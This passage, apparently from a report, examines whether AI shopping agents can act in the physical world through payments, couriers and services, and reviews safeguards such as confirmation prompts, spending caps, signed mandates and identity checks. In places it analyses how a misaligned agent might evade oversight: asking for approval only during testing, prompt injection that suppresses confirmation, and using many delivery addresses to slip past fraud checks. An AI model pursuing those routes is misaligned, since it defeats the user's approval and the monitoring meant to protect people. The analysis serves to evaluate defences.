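The printer is a harder case because its software does select when the ink is sent. Under the looser definition, then, a printer acts through a courier. Its signal does cause a cartridge to travel to a house, and an earlier signal would have brought it sooner, which supports the definition even if some readers may find the result absurd. The printer is uninteresting because it can have only one kind of product sent to one address, whereas Operator could have filled Fowler's cart with anything that Instacart offered. The printer is also a poor counterexample to the no-means claim, since the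 owner approved the purchases in advance.

In practice, the person and the agent often share the choice of item. In Codedojo's *OpenClaw*, a programmer in Japan describes sending an agent a photo of some wipes and asking it to buy a refill. The agent found the right product on Amazon and asked whether to get one pack or six.

The garlic story shows what can happen when nobody settles the quantity. Winstand retells this forum anecdote in *My favorite OpenClaw thread this week*, on the blog of a company that sells computing services to OpenClaw users. A user had given an agent a payment card for the weekly groceries, and all went well for three months. Then the agent selected two kilograms of garlic, about 40 heads, instead of two heads. That is 50 grams a head, a normal size, so the arithmetic at least is believable.

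Winstand treats the episode as an ordinary software error, not a rebellion, which seems right. The user wanted two heads of garlic, but the agent entered a two on a shop page that counted in kilograms. If the story is true, the agent ordered 40 heads, though it is hard to name anyone or anything that wanted that many.

### Causing without intending

The garlic and egg examples both suggest that a physical effect requires neither intention nor a legal agent. A ball, for instance, can break a window without intending to. Software differs from a ball in that its output can specify what should happen, down to the size of the carton, but the printer example shows that specifying something doesn't require a mind either.

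Intention matters for other questions, such as who should pay for the eggs and whether Operator deserves any blame. Whether an agent has something like a goal also matters for predicting what it will do next, because a system that reliably works towards an end may place further orders that build on the first. That is why AI safety researchers worry more about misaligned agents than about faulty printers. But they can study those tendencies by watching what agents do, without first deciding whether the agents have intentions in the human sense.

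The objection that software cannot act in the physical world is a claim about causes. If it is right, an AI's output cannot lead to large physical harm, whatever the AI intends. Saying that Operator never really meant to buy eggs does not address this claim. In Davidson's example, if a wave had thrown the officer against the button, we would no longer say that the officer sank the ship, but the ship would still have sunk.

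## Who authorises the payment

A shop won't normally send anything until someone has paid, so the payment is a natural place to stop an unwanted order. When Operator bought Fowler's eggs, the only safeguard was that OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying, and that safeguard failed.

Companies have since built other ways to let an agent spend money. Some still rely on the agent to ask permission. Others hold the money until a person agrees, or reject any payment above a limit.

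### A card saved in a shop account

The simplest arrangement, and the one Fowler used, is to log the agent in to an account that already has a card. The login is a credential, which lets whoever holds it act on the account. The shop stores the card number and usually displays only the last few digits, so the agent can't use the card at another shop, but it can buy anything the user could buy at that one. The card's credit limit and the bank's fraud checks still apply, but a purchase as small as a carton of eggs is unlikely to exceed the limit or be flagged as fraud.

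Newer agents handle logins more carefully. Meta (2026) keeps a Muse user's passwords in secure storage, and Muse can log in with them without having access to their text. This should stop Muse from revealing a password to a fraudulent website. It doesn't restrict what Muse can buy once it has logged in, so any limit on purchases must be set separately.

### Training the model to ask

OpenAI's main safeguard for Operator was confirmation, which required the user to approve an action before the agent completed it. The *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the product, describes the company's tests.

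OpenAI gave Operator 100 typical requests, such as purchases and email chores, with the safeguards off. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, and included a food delivery order with the wrong item and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking the user to confirm actions reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

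It then tested the finished model on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. The tasks included sending emails and deleting calendar events as well as buying things, so the figure doesn't show how often Operator would have made a purchase without permission.

Six months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported separate results for purchases. Operator's successor asked for confirmation in 91.0% of all the cases where it should have, and in 100.0% of those where it was about to complete a financial transaction. OpenAI thought the overall figure understated the agent's performance, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test.

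The perfect score is encouraging, but OpenAI did not give the number of transactions behind it. If an agent asks for approval in all 300 test purchases, for example, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. With millions of users, that rate would mean many unapproved purchases.

Someone can also hide instructions to the agent in a web page or an email, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI tested this with attacks modelled on those its testers had discovered. ChatGPT agent ignored the planted instructions 95% of the time when using its visual browser, compared with 82% and 89% for two versions of Operator. OpenAI counts confirmations among its defences against these attacks. They probably help, but an instruction that can change what a model buys might also stop it from asking the user to confirm the purchase.

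These results all date from 2025, and no comparable figure seems to be public for Muse or Dots. Even a current figure would be weak evidence of how a misaligned agent would behave, because the tests measured how often a model asked for approval when it had no apparent reason not to. An agent with its own reasons for buying something might ask every time during testing and stop afterwards.

### Checks outside the model

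When a model is trained to ask for confirmation before paying, the user relies on it to follow that rule. A company can instead enforce the rule outside the model, so that an agent that ignores it is blocked. In OpenClaw, for example, users can change the code that makes the agent stop and ask, but doing so doesn't remove a spending limit at their bank.

Muse's Sentinel is a check of this kind. Meta keeps it separate from Muse at the system level, so it can still stop a purchase if Muse skips the approval request, by mistake or on purpose. But Meta also calls Sentinel an agent, so it too may rely on a model's judgement about which actions need a person's approval. Even then, two models are better than one unless both tend to make the same mistakes.

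A payment company can be stricter, because it controls the money. Stripe asks Muse users to approve the total in the chat for every purchase through Link. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link directly, Muse pays with the user's saved payment method. For other shops, Link creates a single-use card number that works only for the approved purchase. The agent can't place a second order with it, and a thief who later steals it from the shop can't use it.

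Link's protection covers only payments made through Link. If Muse logs in to a shop that already has the user's card, the purchase presumably depends on Muse and Sentinel alone. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before buying anything, but TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) says only that purchases "can require explicit approval".

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for its Dots on November 13, 2026. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval. The token is a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent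 nor the shop sees the real card details.

A Dot has no face or fingerprint, so it can't approve a Wallet purchase on the user's behalf. In January 2025, OpenAI relied on a model to ask for confirmation, whereas Wallet withholds the token until the user approves the purchase. This makes the lack of a published confirmation rate for Dots less worrying, at least for purchases through Wallet. But if a Dot signs in to a shop that has the user's card on file, paying with that card would presumably bypass the fingerprint check.

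### Limits set in advance

A user who doesn't want to approve each purchase could set limits beforehand. In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced that they would connect Visa's payment tools to OpenAI's agents. Users would be able to set spending caps, restrict the agent to certain merchants and decide which purchases need approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*. The companies did not yet know exactly what this would look like for users.

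A spending cap enforced by the card network limits the loss even if the agent's judgement fails completely. With a cap of $200 a week, an agent that bought only unwanted goods could waste $10,400 in a year if the user never checked the bill. A list of approved merchants also narrows the choice of goods, but not by much if it includes a large supermarket, and neither limit would block a foolish $40 order there.

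In the first version of Wallet, users approved each purchase with a fingerprint check. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, so this check may be temporary.

Google has proposed a more detailed kind of permission. Its Agent Payments Protocol, which it announced in September 2025, is a set of technical rules that any shop, payment company or agent developer can adopt. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The original design has three:

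- An intent mandate records what the user wants and on what conditions, such as running shoes for under $120 by Friday. The user signs it in advance if the agent is going to buy alone.
- A cart mandate records the exact items and price. A user who is present at checkout signs this one.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

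To sign a mandate, the user's device combines the record with a secret key and produces a code that others can check. If anyone later changes the price or the item, the code no longer matches. This prevents an agent from adding something to a basket after the user has signed for the basket, and gives the shop evidence if the user later denies agreeing. A signature proves that someone gave approval, but not that their choice was sound.

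How much a mandate restricts the agent depends on which kind the user signed. A cart mandate for a particular pair of shoes leaves the agent nothing to choose. With the intent mandate in the example, the agent could pick any running shoes under $120, including a pair the user would dislike.

### How readily models buy

Even with limits set in advance, the agent still decides which permitted purchases to make and when to check with the user first. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), by researchers at the research arm of the Japanese online fashion company ZOZO, tests how well models decide when to check. It argues that an agent may know exactly which shoes someone would like and still have no permission to buy them.

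The researchers used real reviews of clothing on Amazon and hotels on Booking.com to build profiles of shoppers with a recurring concern, such as shoes that fit badly. They paired each profile with a product in ideal conditions: it suited the shopper's taste, the reviews settled the concern, the price was normal and the shopper could return it. They then changed one condition at a time. In one version the reviews disagreed about the fit, and in another the sale was final.

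Fifteen people judged the resulting 270 cases, though most saw only 60. They imagined themselves as the shopper and chose the furthest step they would let an agent take alone: not buying, confirming first or buying automatically. The researchers then gave the same kinds of cases to sixteen models, with standing instructions that ranged from buying only when certain to just buying the best match.

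Under the most cautious instruction, almost no model bought a product when the evidence about the shopper's concern was missing or contradictory. Under the most permissive one, the models bought in about 40% of such cases, though Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 still almost never bought, while GPT-5-mini always did.

In 60% of the purchases on weak evidence, the model bought the product even though its own output had described the evidence as missing or conflicting. Most models also bought products that, according to the information available to them, didn't suit the shopper's taste.

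The models were much better at following a numerical price limit. Within the shopper's limit, price had little effect on purchases under the more permissive instructions. When the price rose to 20% above the limit, purchases fell to 0.4%, and even the models that bought most freely stopped. This is a good reason for users to state a maximum price, whether or not a card network enforces it.

The human judges were more reluctant than many of the models to approve an automatic purchase. Even when all the conditions were ideal, they decided against it in 37 of 63 judgements, and in nearly all of those 37 they asked for confirmation instead of rejecting the item. Agreement among the judges was also low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement probably came from judges following personal rules, because a person's answers to a few dozen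 cases helped predict that person's other answers.

Shimizu and colleagues then turned each judge's answers into a short list of instructions, such as to confirm before buying a non-returnable item, and gave the list to the models. The table shows how often six of the models bought automatically when the judge had not allowed it.

| Model | Without the judge's instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
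| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

All sixteen models improved, but none followed the instructions perfectly. The researchers derived the instructions from the same cases they used in the test, so the results show how well models follow a person's rules, not how well those rules would work on new purchases. The models also failed to make 36% of the purchases that the judges would have allowed, up from 15%.

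A separate check was better at stopping purchases based on weak evidence. Before each purchase, a second model read the product information and the shopper's concern, and judged only whether the information settled the concern. If it didn't, the agent had to ask the user. This check caught every purchase based on weak evidence, even though the second model was in the same class as GPT-5-mini, which had done badly as a buyer. A small model can apparently judge the evidence well enough when that is its only job and nobody has told it to complete a purchase.

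This supports the idea behind Sentinel, but only as a demonstration. The researchers deliberately made the evidence either strong or weak, which made the checker's job easier than it would be on a real shop's pages. The human judges came from the researchers' own network and were not spending their own money. Two were researchers on the study, but excluding them did not change the main conclusions. The sixteen models did not include GPT-6 Astra or the model that powers Muse, so the percentages may not apply to the agents people use now.

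### How much people want to hand over

Shimizu and colleagues also cite a survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries by the consulting firm Accenture, which reported the results in *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026). Accenture ran the survey online in January 2026, according to Chain Store Age.

In the survey, 74% of people would let an agent carry out specific tasks on instruction, such as reordering a product or renewing a subscription. 32% would let it choose what to buy if they could approve the choice before payment. Only 9% would let it start and complete purchases by itself, even within limits they had set.

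Fully automatic buying was acceptable to 12.5% for recurring services such as insurance and utilities, 8.6% for groceries and other routine supplies, and 7.0% for travel. One American interviewee liked the idea of an agent doing everything but wanted "to approve it before it's officially purchased".

The judges in the ZOZO experiment were more willing to let an agent buy than Accenture's survey suggests. They allowed automatic purchases in about 25% of the clothing cases and 50% of the hotel cases, even though travel came last in the survey. One likely reason is that the judges saw a particular hotel with a price and a cancellation policy, while survey respondents were asked about travel in general. People may object less when they can see what the agent would buy and how to undo it. The judges were also risking an imaginary shopper's money, which is easier than risking their own.

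Accenture also reported that 74% of people would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. This is hard to reconcile with the 9%, unless people have little trust in either. The firm advises companies on adopting AI and expects readiness to "grow fast". Gartner (2026), a research company, was more cautious about its own findings. Its analyst Kate Muhl said consumers want help finding and comparing products but do not want to outsource the decision. In one of its surveys, 54% of Americans who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check its accuracy.

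Surveys like these are a weak guide to what people will do once a product is convenient. In January 2026 hardly anyone had used an agent that could pay, and 31% of respondents in Accenture's survey said trying one with cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable. Still, neither survey suggests much demand for removing the approval step right away.

### Approving each purchase or approving in advance

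An approval step protects the user only if the user checks the purchase carefully, which takes time. A PYMNTS tester took less than 30 seconds to reorder toilet paper by hand. Checking an agent's basket and approving it with a fingerprint would take perhaps half as long, so the agent would save the user very little time. But if an agent has spent hours comparing flights for a holiday, a minute of checking at the end is well worth it.

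Asking the buyer to confirm each order is least worthwhile for small, routine purchases, which are also the ones people are most inclined to hand over. Confirmation may also become less reliable with repetition, because someone who has approved forty sensible grocery orders is unlikely to read the next one very closely.

Standing permission saves users the effort of approving each purchase, but it also removes their chance to check it. A user who authorises $200 a week for groceries has not approved any particular basket, and may not notice a mistake until the groceries arrive. Writing better rules in advance helps only partly. Shimizu and colleagues cite Ting Yan's finding that rules written by users protected them less well than approving each action did.

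A compromise is to ask the user to confirm only purchases that look doubtful. In the ZOZO experiment, the second model would have triggered 181 confirmation requests under the most permissive instruction, over 70% fewer than the 657 needed to confirm every purchase. But the user then has to rely on the second model to flag doubtful purchases, and it checked only the evidence about the product. It would have let through a well-documented pair of shoes that the shopper couldn't return.

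Card networks can enforce price limits without any such judgement, which makes the limits the more dependable protection against a misaligned agent. But they are also crude, because an agent could stay within a grocery budget every week and still buy things for a purpose the user knew nothing about.

How purchases are authorised also affects how strongly they count as evidence against the claim that software cannot act in the physical world. A defender of the claim can attribute each ChatGPT Wallet purchase to the person who approved it. That would be much harder if the agent had a weekly allowance, because it might choose and pay for hundreds of items after a single approval.

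The approval step also matters for the detection claim, because the user is often the only person who knows what the agent was supposed to buy. Without that step, only the people and systems processing a strange order are left to notice it, and they don't know what the user wanted.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Banks started worrying about agents' mistakes early on. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership, Fortune (2026) reported that an agent's purchase could lead to a dispute if the customer overspent, the agent bought the wrong item, or the customer denied having authorised the payment. Visa said it would handle disputes, fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks, in which the bank takes the money back from the shop. This does not settle who ends up paying for a disputed purchase.

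If the goods are faulty or never arrive, it hardly matters that an agent ordered them. Wallet users keep their card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. Muse's purchases through Link also have some extra cover, including for lost or damaged items, and eligible ones can be returned free. A user who gets the wrong size can therefore often send it back, which is more useful than deciding who was at fault. Free returns are little help with a non-refundable hotel room or a meal that is already cooked.

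Liability is less clear when the user never agreed to the purchase. Under US federal law, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. Unauthorised use means use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Fowler's purchase fits this definition poorly, because Fowler had logged Operator in and received the eggs, and American law generally treats software as a tool, not as another person. Debit card rules may be even less favourable to the customer, since a payment by someone the customer gave access to usually counts as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. Both sets of rules are decades older than shopping agents, and a bank might well refund a $31.43 purchase anyway to avoid a dispute.

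Better records will settle some disputes, often in the shop's favour. Wallet records what the user allowed the agent to buy each time. This helps the user if the agent bought something else, but if the user approved the wrong item without reading the screen, the same record makes it hard to claim the purchase was unauthorised.

Standing permission makes the question harder, because nobody approves the particular basket. PYMNTS's *Screenless AI Gives Payments a Blank Slate* describes this as a breakdown in the traditional chain of authorisation, with no human at the checkout to confirm what is in the cart. A user who allows $200 a week for groceries has authorised some spending, but it would be odd to say they authorised two kilograms of garlic. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that authorising an agent to spend does not authorise it to judge.

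For now, the user will probably bear the loss when an agent stays within its limits but makes a foolish purchase that the shop won't take back. The developer is better placed to prevent such mistakes, because only the developer can change the model. If developers had to refund these purchases, they would have more reason to make their agents ask the user before buying, although they might make them ask about everything.

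## Delivery addresses and couriers

A paid order still needs a delivery address. Operator had the eggs delivered to Fowler's own address, so the person most likely to complain about the mistake received them. People probably discover most bad orders this way, because even someone who never reads a card statement will notice a delivery of 40 heads of garlic.

A misaligned agent buying goods for its own purposes would gain little by having them delivered to the user. It could try to persuade the user to do something with them, but the user knows what they asked for and may well send back anything strange. To avoid relying on the user, the agent would need a second address and usually a person there to accept the parcel.

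### Parcels with nobody to receive them

Couriers can sometimes deliver a package without meeting anyone. Uber asks recipients to be available at the door or the kerb for deliveries by Uber Connect, its service for sending packages across town. But its guide for drivers, *Connect a new way to earn*, allows a driver who can't reach the recipient to leave the package safely at the door. An agent could therefore probably have a package delivered to an address where nobody is there to receive it.

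Moving a box of printer paper across a city is a physical effect, but it has little further effect until someone takes the box inside, opens it and uses the paper. Until then the box would just sit where it was delivered, and a neighbour might take it in or a thief might steal it. Renting a mailbox or a storage unit would keep it safe, but somebody would still have to collect it, and the rental company may want to know who its customer is.

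### Addresses as a sign of fraud

Thieves who use stolen card numbers have a similar problem, because they need the goods delivered somewhere other than the cardholder's home. Shops and banks have therefore monitored delivery addresses for years.

The bank that issued the card checks the billing address. According to Chase's *AVS and card verification codes*, the payment system sends the bank the street and postal code that the customer entered, and the bank compares them with its records. The bank returns a code showing whether they matched fully, partly or not at all, or couldn't be compared. Most cards issued in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom support the street check, according to Stripe's *Card verification checks*, but some issuers elsewhere do not. Honest customers can fail the check, for example if they move house without telling the bank.

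An agent that pays with the user's own card would normally pass this check, because the billing address would be correct. The bank's comparison doesn't include the delivery address.

That leaves the shop to compare the billing address with the delivery address. Visa (2016) listed a difference between the two as a possible sign of fraud for merchants to look for. It is a weak sign because people often send gifts, and Stripe's *Identifying potential fraud* advises shops only to look at such orders more carefully. According to Stripe's *Online store fraud*, the difference is more suspicious if the parcel is going to another country or to a freight forwarder, a company that receives goods and sends them on.

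Stripe's other warning signs include a customer who asks to change the address after ordering, one card with several delivery addresses, and several cards with the same delivery address. Stripe suggests that shops consider holding valuable orders for 24 to 48 hours if the customer is new or the address is unverified. Shops have to do much of this checking themselves, because Stripe generally can't see the delivery address unless the shop sends it.

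All these checks look for a stranger using someone else's card. A shopping agent uses the user's own account and card, perhaps with years of ordinary purchases on record. If it sent one $30 parcel to an unfamiliar address, the order would look like a gift. The checks should work better against a group of agents that charged hundreds of users' cards and sent everything to one building, since many cards with one address is a standard warning sign. The agents could avoid this by using hundreds of addresses, but then they would need someone at each one.

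The user can judge a single order better than the shop can, because only the user knows whether they have a friend in Tucson. An approval screen that shows the delivery address as clearly as the price would let the user catch some orders that no fraud check could.

### Goods and services

Agents can book services as well as buy goods. Someone still has to use what comes in a parcel, but with a service the work is itself the physical effect. The worker supplies the hands and the skill, as when a cleaner cleans a floor or a taxi driver takes a passenger somewhere.

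This makes some services a more direct way for an agent to affect the world, including by doing damage. If an agent sent a tree surgeon to the wrong house with a convincing work order, the tree surgeon could cut down a healthy oak before the owner got home. Unlike a parcel, the work wouldn't need anyone to receive it, and the owner couldn't send it back.

But a person who works at the site also sees much more than a courier does. A courier who drops off a box might see the front door for ten seconds, while a cleaner has to be let in and may then spend two hours in the rooms. A tree surgeon hired to fell a healthy oak will probably wonder why, and may ring the bell to ask.

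### What couriers know about an order

How much a courier knows depends on the kind of order. An Instacart shopper who collects the groceries has the whole list and handles every item. An Uber Connect driver gets a closed package, the pickup and drop-off points, and perhaps a note from the sender.

Uber requires senders to seal their packages securely and bans many items, including weapons, alcohol, prescription drugs, hazardous materials, jewellery and money. Drivers may not open a package or look inside, as Business Insider reported, so they can't check whether the sender has followed these rules. Uber also disclaims responsibility for the contents.

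Even a courier who can see every item in an order rarely knows what the items are for. An Instacart shopper knows that a customer wants flour, but not whether it is for bread or papier-mâché. Couriers have no reason to ask, and customers would find it strange if they did.

Couriers can refuse a job. Uber's drivers can cancel a package request for any reason, and the company's terms for Australia (Uber, 2020) allowed them to do so even after accepting the job. One refusal makes little difference to an ordinary parcel, because another driver may well take it. Reporting a parcel to the police is more likely to stop it.

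One driver called 911 after a customer asked for a suspicious bag to be taken to an apartment in Atlanta, and investigators found marijuana in it, according to WSB-TV. Another driver told the station that a package "just smelled funny". The driver in Business Insider's story drove to a police substation and sat outside, worried that the customer could see the detour on the app.

That worry helps explain why other drivers complete such jobs. The customer knows the driver's first name, vehicle and licence plate. A driver in Miami described the decision as a choice between morality and safety, and told NBC, "You have to choose your safety." Entrepreneur's *Uber Courier Drivers Are Concerned Their Cars Are Being Used*, which quotes the remark, also reports that police in Chicago and the Tampa area had seen cases, while police in Washington and Houston said the problem was not an issue there.

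In these cases the drivers became suspicious because of a smell or something odd about the request. This partly supports the claim that people would notice and stop harmful requests, but only when something about the delivery is noticeably unusual. A sealed box of batteries going to a suburban house, by contrast, has no smell and looks like thousands of other parcels.

### Unwitting helpers and the Ohio shooting

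Unwitting helpers, like the warehouse workers who pack whatever the computer lists, may fully understand their own step of a plan. A driver who takes a package from one house to another knows both addresses but may not know that the package is full of stolen money.

Telephone scammers have used drivers in this way for years, and in one case a driver was killed. On March 25, 2024, scammers repeatedly called William Brock, an elderly farmer in Clark County, Ohio. They demanded $12,000 and threatened to kill him and his family. According to investigators, the same people then sent an Uber driver to his house. The driver, Lo-Letha Toland-Hall, 61, believed she was there to collect a package. Court TV's *Man sentenced for killing Uber driver sent to his home by scammers* (2026) reports that there is no evidence she knew about the scam.

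Brock thought she was one of the criminals. Video from her dashboard camera shows her backing away and yelling for help while Brock demands her phone and threatens to shoot her in the leg. Brock shot her six times, and she died in surgery.

Brock claimed self-defence. On January 14, 2026, a jury found him guilty of murder, felonious assault and kidnapping. The judge refused to acquit him or order a new trial (WHIO-TV, *Judge makes ruling on request for new trial in murder case*), and on February 2 sentenced him to 21 years to life (Dayton Daily News, *83-year-old man gets 21 years to life for murder of Uber driver*, 2026). His lawyer said he would appeal. The FBI was still looking for the scammers, and after the verdict the county prosecutor said that they had not "been brought to justice" (NTD, *83-Year-Old Convicted of Killing Ohio Uber Driver*).

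The scammers only made phone calls and ordered a driver, without having to go to Ohio or meet anyone. A program can also hold a phone conversation and order a driver, so nothing the scammers did that morning required a body. This is strong evidence against the claim that someone without a physical presence cannot act in the physical world.

The case is much weaker evidence that such a person can control what happens. The scammers could send Toland-Hall to the house, but once she was there they couldn't calm Brock down or explain anything to her. They presumably wanted $12,000 and no police, but the result was a killing, a murder trial and a federal investigation. A person or program that directs strangers from a distance has to rely on them to react as expected.

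### Official warnings about couriers

Most of these scams end without violence. In 2021 a driver in Florida delivered $17,500 of a 78-year-old woman's money to the person who had hired the car. The driver cooperated with detectives, who brought no charges, according to WINK News' *Updated grandparents scam involves Uber drivers* (2021). Almost five years later another Florida sheriff's office was still warning about the same method. News4Jax's *Scammers using rideshare drivers to steal thousands from victims* (2026) describes a version in which the caller poses as a bank employee or an official and tells the victim to withdraw cash, package it and wait for a driver.

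Uber bans money from its package service, but scammers have still used it to move cash because the drivers don't know they are carrying any. In cases reported to the Cape Coral Police Department, also in Florida, callers told victims to hide the cash from the driver in unusual packaging.

The FBI put losses from schemes in which couriers collected cash or precious metals at more than $55 million between May and December 2023. Georgia's attorney general, Chris Carr, has described the courier in a related scam as usually an "unwitting Uber or Lyft driver", according to the Miami Herald. But the FBI's *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (2026) describes couriers who prove their identity by giving the victim a password or showing a dollar bill with a serial number agreed in advance. Those couriers have good reason to suspect that something is wrong. The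 FBI's loss figures don't separate them from unwitting couriers, so the full $55 million shouldn't be attributed to unwitting couriers alone.

A driver in Rochester, Minnesota, recognised the scam and ended the trip before meeting a victim, KROC News reported. In Parma, Ohio, the Uber drivers hadn't noticed anything, but relatives of victims alerted the police. Officers stopped the drivers on arrival, followed them to the drop-off point and made arrests, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Watch out for scammers sending couriers to your door for cash*. A misaligned agent would have the same weakness if it needed someone to pick up its parcels, because the police could follow a courier to that person and ask who had sent the instructions.

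### Robots and other automated deliveries

If a machine delivers a package, no courier is there to smell it or call the police. By late 2026, machines made only a tiny share of deliveries.

Serve Robotics, one of the larger American operators of sidewalk robots, had 2,000 of them in 20 cities at the end of 2025 (Serve Robotics, 2026). They are wheeled boxes that mostly carry restaurant meals over short distances. The company's revenue that year was $2.7 million, while DoorDash's couriers alone earned more than $20 billion, over 7,000 times as much.

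Automated deliveries are also few compared with DoorDash's orders. By November 2025, Serve Robotics (2025) had completed "well over 100,000" deliveries since becoming a separate company in 2021. DoorDash handled 903 million orders worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or about 9.8 million a day, which is 100,000 roughly every 15 minutes. Starship Technologies, an older company, has made millions of robot deliveries, many of them on university campuses, and drones and driverless cars bring some orders in a few American cities. But even ten million automated deliveries would equal only about one day of DoorDash orders.

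Growth in 2026 was slower than Serve had hoped. Its fleet was still "more than 2,000" robots in August, when it served over 4,000 restaurants in areas with about 3 million people (Serve Robotics, 2026). That month it cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $26 million to between $9 million and $10 million. According to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*Serve Robotics携手Grubhub拓展机器人配送*, 2026), Uber had sold its entire stake after robot deliveries fell for the first time and the companies disagreed about how to run the robots. Serve's chief executive blamed the change in the arrangement with Uber, not weak demand. The lower forecast is still more than three times the 2025 revenue, though some of it comes from hospital robots. DoorDash has also built its own robot, Dot (unrelated to OpenAI's Dots). In November 2025, Newsday reported that it was about to start work around Phoenix.

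Robot deliveries still need people. Someone at the restaurant cooks the meal and puts it in the robot, and the customer usually has to come outside to collect it. In that respect, a robot is less useful to an agent with nobody at the address than a human courier, who can leave the bag on the step.

Delivery robots change who can refuse a job. Thousands of couriers each decide for themselves, and some will turn down or report a job that others accept. With robots, the operating company decides for the whole fleet. It could ban a suspicious customer everywhere at once, and its cameras may record more than a courier would remember. But if the company's software wrongly approved an order, there would be no courier to reconsider it. Widespread robot delivery would also weaken the argument that an AI needs people who could stop working for it, though at the current scale the effect is slight.

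### What an agent could get couriers to do

Couriers are easy to hire for ordinary deliveries. The customer doesn't need to interview them or explain anything, and Uber says its package deliveries usually arrive within the hour. The price is low enough for a household to pay without much thought. An agent with an account and a way to pay could use a courier to send most legal objects that fit in a car boot across a city.

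An agent could get much less help with anything more complicated. Uber Connect is for local trips, and its Australian terms in 2020 limited packages to 20 kilograms and A$100 in value. A driver won't store the parcel for a month, assemble what is inside or fix it when it breaks. If an agent ordered forty parts for a machine by mail, couriers could bring them to a garage, but the agent would still need a mechanic to build it.

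It would be harder to hide the machine's purpose from the mechanic than from the couriers. Forty couriers might each carry one box, needing only an address and learning nothing, while the mechanic would open all of them and spend weeks putting the parts together in the garage. Someone with the skill to build the machine can often tell what it does, and has plenty of time to ask about it. The agent might satisfy the mechanic with a false explanation, or with enough money, but it would have to keep the story consistent for weeks with someone who knew the subject.

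## Identity checks and restricted goods

Banks and some sellers can ask questions much earlier than a mechanic, who can question a machine only once the parts have reached the garage. Banks must find out who is opening an account, and sellers of some goods must find out who is buying them and why. A shopping agent has no passport, date of birth or profession, but in practice many of these checks don't affect it, because its user has already passed them.

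### Who holds the account

Banks check identity most thoroughly, largely because of laws against money laundering. Before an American bank opens an account, it must collect the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, such as a Social Security number. It must then verify the customer's identity, for example by examining a passport or comparing the details with a credit agency's records. Banks that issue credit cards have much the same duty, and British and EU law is similar. A company can hold an account too, but the bank normally has to identify the people who own or control the company.

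Payment wallets often rely on banks to check identity. When someone adds a card to a phone wallet, the bank that issued the card may send a code to their phone or ask them to approve the step in the bank's app. A service that holds customers' money, such as PayPal, must identify its customers itself and may ask for an official document.

Delivery platforms often require only a phone number, an email address and a means of payment to open a customer account. They check couriers more closely, with identity documents and background checks, because couriers go to strangers' homes. If a platform needs to identify a customer, its best lead is often the payment card, which it can trace to the customer's bank.

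These checks mostly happen once, when the account opens, and later purchases rely on them. When Fowler logged Operator in to Instacart, it was using the account of an existing customer with a valid card, so it didn't need to be verified itself. Similarly, an office assistant can order stationery through an employer's account without being checked by the supplier, which has already checked the employer.

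Some checks, however, require the user's body, which an agent doesn't have. EU rules generally require two independent proofs of identity for an online payment. These can be something the customer knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, or a physical feature, such as a fingerprint. The fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet similarly links a particular payment to a living person, while the check at account opening links only the account to one.

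Identity checks therefore make it hard for an agent to open an account with no person behind it, but they do little to stop an agent that already has a verified user's login. If an agent ordered something harmful, the checks could also help investigators find the account holder quickly, though that person might not have known about the order.

### Giving the agent an identity

A shop that knows who its customer is may not know whether the customer or an agent is clicking. One remedy is for the agent to identify itself, and OpenAI had ChatGPT agent attach a digital signature to every request it sent to a website so that the site could confirm where the request came from. Without the signature, a request could appear to come from an ordinary Chrome browser. The signature identifies the product, so a shop can use it to block or admit the agent, but it doesn't show who the user is or what the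 user has allowed.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying each agent to a person who is liable for what it does. The paper rejects making agents themselves liable, since AI has no legal status. It also argues that a secret signing key is not enough to identify an agent, because whoever holds the key might not be the user, or might have altered the agent's program.

The system first scans the user's face with a camera and converts the scan into a list of 128 numbers, which the agent stores in its settings. Before a sensitive operation, the system scans the operator's face and compares the new list, *a*, with the stored one, *b*, by calculating (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), the cosine of the angle between them. Very similar faces give a result close to 1, and the agent refuses to work if the result falls below a fixed threshold.

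The user also proves their identity to an approved institution and registers the agent on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain. The entry links the user's identifier to a code calculated from the agent's program, so any change to the program changes the code. The user's real name can stay private because the system uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

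When the agent contacts a shop, it sends a proof that the right person activated it, that the registered program is running, and that each step followed properly from the one before. It also sends a credential, signed with the user's key, that describes the permitted task. The shop can verify all this without seeing the user's face or the agent's code.

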